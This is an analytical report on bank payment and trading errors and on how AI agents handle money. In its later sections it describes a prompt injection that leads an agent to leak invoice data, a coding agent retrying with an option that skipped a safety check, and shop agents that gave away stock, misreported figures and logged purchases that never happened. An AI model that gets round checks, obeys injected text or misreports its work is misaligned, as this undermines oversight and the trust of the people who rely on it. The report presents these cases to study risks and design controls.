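
Citibank also had advantages that most companies wouldn't. It knew who every recipient was, and they were professional investors under a New York court's jurisdiction. Furman quickly froze the money, and the firms agreed to extend the freeze through the trial. The money was still frozen when the appeals court ruled. If the manufacturer pays a fraudster who empties the account within an hour, there may be nothing left for a court to freeze the following week.

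In response to the 2021 ruling, participants in the loan market added "erroneous payment" clauses, nicknamed "Revlon Blockers", to their standard agreements, according to *Second Circuit Determines Agent’s Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders Does Not ...*, a note on the appeal by the law firm Vinson & Elkins. The clauses are meant to prevent lenders from keeping money that an administrative agent sends by mistake. The manufacturer could ask its large suppliers to accept a similar clause, which would settle in advance whether they may keep a mistaken payment. It would still have to collect the money, and the clause would not bind a recipient that hadn't signed it.

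Lenders voluntarily returned $385 million to Citibank, so mistaken payments aren't always lost. But a treasurer who relied on the industry's custom would have expected all of the principal back, and most of it wasn't returned voluntarily. When a company sets the limit on a payment system, it is safer to assume that money sent to an outsider won't come back.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, nearly four years after the Revlon payment, Citibank's parent, Citigroup, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. This error was far larger than the Revlon payment but cost Citigroup very little. It became public in February 2025 through a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times republished as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

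The incident began with four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. A sanctions check stopped them in mid-March, and although the bank soon cleared them, they remained stuck in its system. Citigroup's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the user had to delete. The employee didn't delete them. A second employee assigned to check the entry also missed the error, and the bank posted the entry at the start of the next business day.

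The published accounts don't explain how the zeros produced that figure. Adding 15 zeros to 280 would have given $280 quadrillion.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry was posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. As in the Revlon case, someone found the error by looking at the balances after people who looked at the entry had missed it. The size of the error must have made it easier to notice. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) gives Citigroup's market value as about $150 billion, so the credit was about 540 times that amount.

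No money left the bank because the entry only moved a balance between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts. Sending it outside the bank would have taken another step, whereas Flexcube recorded the Revlon repayment and sent the money in a single step. Citigroup told Lake that a payment of that size "could not actually have been executed" and that its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. It is easy to believe that the payment couldn't have been executed, but the claim about the controls is the bank's own assessment, and the incident didn't test it. A control that blocks an $81 trillion payment might not block one for $2.8 million, which would still be a serious error if the intended amount was $280.

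A limit on the size of any single credit would have caught the $81 trillion, even if it were set high enough that it almost never delayed a real credit. It would not have caught the $2.8 million. To catch that, the backup screen could have compared the new entry with the four stuck payments, whose amounts the bank already had on record. This check would have caught an error of any size without relying on anyone to count zeros.

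Citigroup has made other large processing errors since the Revlon payment. An internal report seen by the Financial Times listed ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. The bank defined a near miss as processing the wrong amount but eventually recovering the funds, so some of these payments may have left the bank. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of this size were unusual among American banks. They may well be right, but banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so comprehensive data isn't available for comparison.

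Citigroup had been under orders to improve its controls since the Revlon payment. Lake links that payment to a $400 million fine, and in 2024 regulators fined the bank another $136 million for failing to fix problems with its data. Citigroup said the $81 trillion entry showed why it was replacing manual processes and automating its controls. Automation would have helped with that entry if it had spared the employee from retyping the payments. But Flexcube's default was also automated, and it sent out $894 million because nobody overrode it.

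Both errors happened when staff used an unusual procedure for a transaction that the normal one couldn't handle. If AI agents take over many of these exceptions, as companies hope, the backup screens and workarounds will need limits at least as strict as those on the main payment system, because agents would use them much more often than people do now.

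## Citigroup's 2022 trading error and the 711 warnings

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but created orders to sell $444 billion. The trader saw a list of 711 warnings and dismissed most of them with a single click. Citigroup's systems kept nearly all of the orders from reaching the market, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million. In the 2020 Revlon case, staff at Citibank, part of the same group, saw one vague warning before they released the payment.

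Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms behave in markets, published detailed findings in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, published its own detailed findings in a separate *Final Notice* (2024). The brokerage settled with both regulators and paid fines totalling £61.6 million.

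### How the basket grew

On the morning of 2 May, a British public holiday, a client asked to sell futures on a world share index. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so one of its traders set out to hedge part of the risk by selling European shares. The tool traders could use to calculate how many shares of each company to sell was unavailable, so the trader entered the hedge directly into the order system as a basket that tracked a European index.

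The system accepted either a value in dollars or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders totaling $444 billion in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

The trader checked the size of the basket before going on, but looked at a field that depended on an outside price feed. Because the feed was down, the system substituted a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. If the system had shown an error or a blank when it had no price, the trader would have had a reason to check those fields.

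### What each layer stopped

The table follows the orders from entry to cancellation.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted there, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
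| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Some published figures differ because they measure different things. The FCA says in its press summary that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, which is the sum of the $248 billion and the $7 billion. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages, but hard blocks stopped only 58 orders. Seven orders probably triggered two messages each by breaking both hard limits, one on value and one on the number of shares.

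The figures for the last stages don't quite add up. Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion, and rounding can't fully explain the difference. The figures would match if the regulators had also subtracted the $1.4 billion already sold, but neither notice confirms this. The 242 suspended orders weren't harmless. Citigroup had sold some shares under 283 of the 284 orders, so nearly all of the suspended ones had started trading before a control stopped them.

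### A list that nobody could read in time

The order system put every warning into one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Reading all 711 would have taken 40 screens and, at two seconds a line, about 24 minutes. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling. The trader chose to override, which dismissed 646 soft warnings together, though the hard blocks still applied.

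Most of the messages concerned single stocks. Only the warning about the whole basket, which the system triggered at $100 million, addressed the actual mistake. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing prices it gave no amount: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" was Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket.)

A better window would have shown the total first and asked the trader to confirm that one figure. The next window did nearly that, displaying 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader had already checked a figure that seemed right, and may have treated the last window as a formality. A clear warning is better than an obscure one, but it is still a soft warning that the trader can override.

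Traders also had reason to think that these warning windows didn't matter. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed one that correctly described a fault in a $12.5 million basket. The loss was minor, and the trader later explained that the warning appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders were overriding soft warnings appropriately. A record of overrides could have shown which warnings traders dismissed every day, and the firm could then have removed the useless ones or turned the important ones into hard blocks.

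### The missing limit on the whole basket

The order system had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. With 349 stocks, the limit would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk used the same order system without this limit, and both regulators concluded that the limit would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup added it in London 11 days after the error. Like Knight Capital, whose $2 million account limit wasn't connected to its orders, Citigroup already had a suitable control but had not applied it where the error happened.

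A treasury can make the same mistake with a payment file. Suppose the manufacturer's program reads amounts in cents as euros, so that every payment is 100 times too large. The €50,000 per-transaction limit stops the €48,000 invoice, which becomes €4.8 million, but a €400 invoice goes out as €40,000. A cumulative limit of €200,000 would stop the sixth payment of that size. The program could also hold the entire file once several payments hit a hard block, since the rest probably contain the same error. At Citigroup, that rule would have stopped all 349 orders, because 58 of them had already failed.

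The new $4 billion limit is still loose. It is 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, and higher than the $1.4 billion Citigroup sold by mistake. The total value of a basket 20 times too large would trigger only soft warnings. Citigroup also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. For orders that go through the execution algorithm, it added a hard block on any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading, which already applied to orders that traders sent directly to exchanges. The block is probably more useful than the lower limit for each stock, because it adjusts to what is normal for that stock. The manufacturer could similarly compare each payment with the supplier's past invoices.

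### An old threshold and a new set of watchers

The execution system suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup set this threshold at 5% in 2015 and raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing more widely. Nobody reviewed it for the next 26 months. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

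Raising the threshold may have been sensible at the time, because a 5% limit could have suspended many legitimate orders in a volatile market. The mistake was not setting an end date for the change. If the manufacturer raises its daily payment limit to €600,000 for December bonuses, the system should restore the old limit on 1 January unless someone with authority renews the increase.

The brokerage had problems with other controls too. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed the maximum size in an automated pricing system about 985 times without approval, unaware that company policy required it. In January 2021, staff switched off a check in the order router because another system already performed it. A software bug then disabled three more controls, including the one that blocked duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until the exchange did in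 May, when the router generated over a million orders in one stock at about 600 a second. Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time, and the PRA criticised it for never testing what happened to an order after someone wrongly overrode a warning.

Citigroup also relied on people to catch errors. The team that normally monitored the London desk's orders had had a vacancy for a year, and its staff were on leave on 2 May. At 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the mistaken order, the team handed monitoring over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds but didn't pass them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the sudden fall in European markets. Although the cause was on their own screens, they called other trading desks and searched the news for it.

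A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. (Both notices sometimes call these "information alerts", but the numbers match only the suspensions.) This team emailed the first desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The second team could only alert the first, and neither contacted the trader.

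### How slow execution limited the damage

The execution algorithm spread each order over the rest of the day, following the stock's usual trading pattern, so Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion before the trader cancelled. Those sales still disturbed the market, and an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It should have shown a Citigroup position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on a fall, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. At the average rate of about $100 million a minute, Citigroup sold roughly $350 million of shares in those three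 and a half minutes.

Slow execution gave the trader time to notice the error, but the discovery was partly luck, since the trader was looking for a different one. To use that time well, a company needs a scheduled check and a stop button that works on the first try. The manufacturer could release 10 payments from a batch of 300, compare them with the invoices and the bank's record, and then release the rest. This works less well for a single large payment, which leaves all at once. The company can instead hold that payment for an hour after approval and check it against a source the approver didn't see.

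### How often people approve agents' requests

Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once. Someone who supervises an AI agent usually gets permission requests one at a time, but there can be hundreds in a day. Most of the recent evidence on how people respond to them comes from programmers and volunteers, not treasury staff.

The largest figures come from the AI developer Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a programmer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. Neither post gives the number of requests or the share that were dangerous.

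Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check it had built.

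Two smaller experiments included both good and bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked American adults outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers through social media and had each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

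| Group and setting | Acceptable requests approved | Bad requests approved | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users, real work | Unknown | Unknown | 97% |
| Anthropic's 1,053 testers, coding study | Not published | 86% | Not published |
| Yan's 34 participants who approved every action, simulated day | 94% | 40% | 73% |
| Hossain and colleagues' 20 participants with an ordinary prompt | 92% | 55% | 73% |

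"Bad" means something different in each study. In Yan's study, it included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the 34 participants allowed, and some may have welcomed the help. The two unrequested purchases, $12 for travel insurance and $25 for an airport lounge pass, are closer to treasury work, and about a third of the participants approved each one.

Hossain and colleagues tested a scenario that a treasurer could easily face. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then requests approval to send it to the auditor. The auditor is on the allowlist and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

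When the researchers added the user's instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, approval of bad requests fell from 55% to 32.5%. It fell to 24% when they also summarised what the steps would do together. The second drop could be due to chance, and people with the summary also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. With more to read, people took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the summary, compared with 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. In J.P. Morgan's example of an agent proposing a hedge, the treasurer approved the trade in nine seconds.

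People may overestimate how carefully they check. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about their use of coding agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's experiment covered different people, but only 14% of them noticed a clearly dangerous command, which would be surprising if half of all users read requests carefully.

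### What an approval rate leaves out

The last two rows of the table have the same overall approval rate, 73%, but one group let through 40% of bad requests and the other 55%. You can't tell from the approval rate how many requests were bad or whether the reviewer rejected the right ones. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 payments and 30 are faulty. A reviewer who catches all 30 and approves everything else has an approval rate of 97%, the same as a reviewer who rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one faulty payment.

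The rate also covers only the requests that people see. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, it attributes the problem to users who had let the agent act without asking. Because the study covers only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

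Yan's results suggest that people are reluctant to settle such questions in advance. Another group of 35 participants could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions that the agent asked about. A treasurer who sets "ask" for every payment only postpones the decision, possibly until they are busier.

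An approval rate can also depend on what the agent asks people to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its single actions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, the step from planning to execution made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but almost 15% of the last actions before a user interrupted. People seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% rejection rate isn't evidence that they would spot a dangerous plan. The agent also may not follow a plan that the user has approved.

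Long queues probably make reviewers worse. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly also get through more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a tiring reviewer and argues that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending only some. With Anthropic's figures, if a filter kept the reviewer fresh, it would need to pass on only about 30% of the dangerous requests for the reviewer to catch the same 5% overall. Both catch rates are so low, though, that neither reviewer should be the main protection for a company's money.

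Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised that to only 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. As with Citibank's three reviewers, the second opinion added little because people mostly missed the same cases. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

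Planted errors are a better test of reviewers than their approval rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing them in with real requests and tracking how many the reviewers catch, how long they spend on each request, and how many requests they handle per hour. The manufacturer could plant a duplicate invoice or a changed account number, with a hard block that stops the payment even if someone approves it. It would need a fair number of these tests, because a reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

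The company also needs to check who can dismiss a warning. Anthropic describes a case in which a safety check stopped a coding agent from installing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. If a payment system shows its soft warnings to the agent that entered the payment, the agent can dismiss them, as Citigroup's trader did, without any person seeing them.

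## A language model tested as a bank's cash manager

People approve most of what AI agents ask to do, so a company that relies on approvals also relies on the agent's own judgement. The economists Iñaki Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements and Ajit Desai of the Bank of Canada tested that judgement in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025) by asking OpenAI's o3 model what it would do as a bank's cash manager. Its advice was mostly sensible and very cautious, but the problems were invented and nobody was trying to mislead it. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a model run a small shop where customers could bargain, and the shop at first lost money.

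### Why banks hold back payments

Banks send each other large payments through real-time gross settlement systems, such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in Britain. Each payment settles immediately ("real-time") and in full, even if the other bank owes money in return ("gross").

Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $95 million. If they settled only the difference at the end of the day, Bank A would need $5 million. Under gross settlement, Bank A needs $100 million if it pays first, but only $5 million of its own if it waits for Bank B's payment and passes that money on.

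Banks get this money, called liquidity, from the central bank by pledging assets as collateral. Liquidity is costly because a bank can't use the pledged assets for anything else, but having too little delays payments. The cash manager decides how much to obtain in the morning and how quickly to send payments during the day. If every bank waits for the others to pay first, payments can stop altogether, which is called gridlock.

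A corporate treasurer makes a similar choice between keeping idle cash and paying suppliers late, though usually over days instead of hours.

### Holding $10 for a payment that might not come

In the first experiment, the model had $10 of liquidity and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. The model delayed both small payments to keep the full $10 available.

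Aldasoro and Desai then varied the chance of the urgent payment and ran each version ten times.

| Chance of the urgent payment | Runs in which the model delayed both $1 payments |
|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5% | 10 out of 10 at each level |
| 0.25% | 9 out of 10 |
| 0.1% | 7 out of 10 |

They read this as a clear and consistent precautionary motive. But an answer that barely changes when the risk falls from 50% to 0.5% may also show poor judgement. At some point the urgent payment is so unlikely that the bank should pay what it owes.

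The prompt gave no delay costs, so there is no single correct point to switch, but we can work out what the model's answers imply. Waiting certainly delays $2. Sending the $2 delays the urgent $10 payment only if that payment arrives, which at a 0.5% chance is an average of 5 cents delayed. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if delaying a dollar of the urgent payment costs at least 40 times as much as delaying a dollar of the others. At a 0.1% chance, it has to cost at least 200 times as much. Some payments may be that urgent, but a careful cash manager would want to know whether this one was before delaying customers' money. With the delay costs from the third experiment (1% for an ordinary payment and 1.5% for an urgent one), the bank should send the $2 whenever the chance is below about 13%.

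### A plan that could leave the bank $1 short

The second experiment added a possible incoming payment. The model again had $10, with a $1 payment and a $2 payment waiting to be sent. It had a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the next one.

| Sent in the first period | Balance if the $2 arrives | Balance if it doesn't | Chance of being unable to make the urgent payment |
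|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12 | $10 | 0% |
| $1 | $11 | $9 | 5% |
| $2 | $10 | $8 | 5% |
| Both ($3) | $9 | $7 | 50% |

The model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment until it could see whether the extra money arrived. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that this wasn't fully optimal. Sending the $2 payment first would have carried the same 5% risk and settled twice as much, though any shortfall would have been $2 instead of $1.

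The second half of the plan was worse. If the incoming $2 arrived and the model then sent the payment it had held, the bank would have $9 and couldn't make an urgent $10 payment. It would have been safer to hold both payments, wait for the incoming $2 and then send only the $2 payment, which would leave exactly $10. A short program that checked all four combinations would have found this.

### How much liquidity to buy

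The third experiment included costs, so it gives the best check on the model's choice. Before the day began, the model had to decide how much liquidity to buy at a cost of 1.5%. The day then had three periods:

1. A $5 payment is waiting, and delaying it costs 1%. The bank has a 99% chance of receiving $5.
2. An urgent $10 payment arrives with 90% probability, and delaying it costs 1.5%. The bank again has a 99% chance of receiving $5.
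3. The bank must make any remaining payments, and has to borrow at a rate above 1.5% if it is short.

The model chose to buy $5. To compare that with the alternatives, this example assumes borrowing costs 2%. The $5 costs 7.5 cents at the start. The bank then runs short only if the urgent payment arrives and at least one of the two incoming payments doesn't, and the probability of that is about 1.8%. In nearly all those cases, the bank pays 15 cents for the delay and 10 cents to borrow $5. This risk adds less than half a cent to the expected cost.

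| Liquidity bought | Cost at the start | Average cost of delays and borrowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nothing | About 23¢ | About 23¢ |
| $5 | 7.5¢ | About 0.4¢ | About 8¢ |
| $10 | 15¢ | Under 0.01¢ | About 15¢ |

The model made the right choice, because buying $5 is cheaper than buying $10 at any borrowing rate below about 80%.

But the model got the risk wrong. The summary of its reasoning put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%, when the true figure is about 40 times as high. The error did no harm because both figures are small, but it would have mattered if running short were much more expensive. At the true probability, the bank should buy $10 of extra liquidity once a shortfall costs more than about $4. At the model's figure, the purchase would be justified only above about $167. A treasurer who read the model's explanation before approving its choice would have had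 little reason to check the probability, because it looked plausible and the choice was correct.

### Consistency and suspicious payments

Aldasoro and Desai ran each of the three original prompts ten times. The model gave its usual answer in all ten runs of the first, nine of the second and eight of the third. In the exceptions it was more cautious, delaying both payments or buying more liquidity. They conclude that consistency fell slightly as the problems became more complex, which is plausible, but ten runs per prompt are too few to establish it. A model that gives the same answer in eight of ten runs could have a long-run rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Extra caution can also cost money, since buying $10 of liquidity in the third experiment costs nearly twice as much as buying $5.

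In the first experiment, the model still gave the same answer in every run when the researchers replaced "urgent" with words such as "important", or changed the amounts from dollars to thousands, millions or billions of dollars.

In a final exercise, ChatGPT's agent mode opened an online form, answered multiple-choice questions about cash management and submitted it without help. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent could process, defer, verify or flag them, and it tended to ask for a person to get involved. This is encouraging, but the question included the client's usual range and listed "flag" as an answer. In a real payment queue, the agent would have to notice the pattern among thousands of ordinary transfers. Aldasoro and Desai also don't report a score for the exercise.

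### Five levels of autonomy

Aldasoro and Desai describe five levels at which AI could work in payment systems.

| Level | What the system does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Sends simple alerts and answers questions about balances | Every decision |
| 2. Assistant | Recommends actions, such as moving liquidity | Carrying out or rejecting the recommendation |
| 3. Operator | Carries out predefined tasks, such as sending non-urgent payments under set rules | Writing the rules |
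| 4. Actor | Changes priorities and strategy as conditions change | Setting the risk limits |
| 5. Agent | Runs the whole process and makes its own decisions | Minimal oversight |

The levels measure a system's authority rather than its intelligence, so an ordinary cash sweep already works at level 3. The experiments mainly tested level 2. In a later policy brief, Aldasoro and Desai describe the tests as "assistant-level", with people carrying out or overriding the model's proposals. They place the form exercise at level 3, but submitting answers to a questionnaire is very different from sending payments.

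The study therefore can't show how a model would behave with access to a live payment system. In the second and third experiments, the prompts stated the probabilities, which a real cash manager has to estimate. Nobody sent the model a false invoice or a misleading email. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 for nearly everything and repeated only key scenarios on GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with consistent results. They did not compare the models with human cash managers.

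The tests also involved only one bank at a time, and caution that protects one bank can hurt others. If two banks each wait for the other's payment before sending their own, neither payment settles. Aldasoro and Desai note that their model considered only its own costs, and warn that banks relying on similar systems could start behaving in the same way. The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) raises the possibility that agents choosing when to pay could change the flow of liquidity during the day. Danisman, Desai and colleagues have since examined how several agents affect one another, in the 2026 conference paper *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems*.

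### The journal's more cautious wording

The *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures* later published a version of the study whose abstract reports the same kind of experiments but makes smaller claims.

| Subject | Working paper, November 2025 | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Whether an AI agent "can perform" liquidity management | Whether AI models "can assist with" it |
| The result | The agent "closely replicates" prudent practices | Its recommendations are "broadly consistent" with them |
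| The advice | "Calibrated recommendations" | "Recommendations" |
| What could follow | General-purpose models could automate routine tasks | They may assist people, and specialised systems could automate "bounded tasks" |

Aldasoro and Desai's revised wording fits the evidence better. "Calibrated" was hard to justify when the model misjudged one probability by a factor of 40 and barely reacted to large changes in another. The last change matters most to a treasurer, because they no longer suggest in the journal version that a general-purpose model could do the routine work alone.

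### A shop whose customers could bargain

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. They told the model to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

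According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without the model knowing, acted as the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the model misbehave.

The shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts and free items. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

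Claude gave the shop's money away, whereas o3 had been too cautious with the imaginary bank's cash. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and no customers made requests in the bank experiments. But the models and tasks were also different, so this doesn't prove that bargaining caused the change.

### What changed in the second phase

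Anthropic's second account, *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a much better business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic published charts of the profits but gave no total in the text. The scale was small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company's whole network of seven vending machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods by that month.

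Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It also gave the agent customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost, and let it collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure that required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

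These changes overlapped, and the employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic still gave the agent no way to pay for purchases itself, so that it would always check with a person before buying.

Adding a second agent as a supervisor helped much less. This "CEO", named Seymour Cash, set sales targets and decided whether to grant requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which give up all the revenue from a sale. Seymour turned down more than 100 requests but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic noted that Seymour shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because the same underlying model ran both, much as Citibank's three reviewers shared one false belief. A useful limit would have covered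 discounts, refunds and credits together, because a limit on discounts alone would have missed the other two.

Seymour's financial reporting was also unreliable. In one message that Anthropic quotes, Seymour gave a sales target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap, which an ordinary spreadsheet would have calculated, is $12,350.80.

The agents also remained easy to persuade. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea "brilliant" and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. US law has banned onion futures like this since 1958, and the agents dropped the contract only when another employee told them so. An allowlist of contract types would have blocked it even if the agents didn't know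 the law. In another case, employees voting on a name for the CEO convinced the shopkeeper that they had elected a colleague to the job, and Anthropic had to step in.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the setup in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000, according to Futurism. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how the reporters talked it into giving away all its inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

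### Tests of financial judgement in 2026

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people couldn't do much better than AI at running the office vending machine. He sells this technology, but he also conceded that the agents do worse in more complicated businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests some progress since the newsroom test. But it lost track of orders when many requests came in at once, and it recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event. A treasury would catch false entries like these by checking them against the bank's records, not by reading the agent's own notes.

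A café in Stockholm run by a Google Gemini agent had similar trouble. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month the agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700. Some of the money went on setting up the business, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thought the agent had forgotten earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the text it could process at once.

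Newer models do well in simulations. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. Real businesses have been harder. In a test published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 even though it sold nothing, which shows that a ranking by profit can reward an agent for doing almost nothing. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, so the test is weak evidence about long-term profits.

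A company might not notice that its agent is getting poor prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold 69 employees' belongings, striking 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel trial markets, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. People still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A treasurer should therefore compare an agent's exchange rates with market prices rather than rely on satisfaction with the agent.

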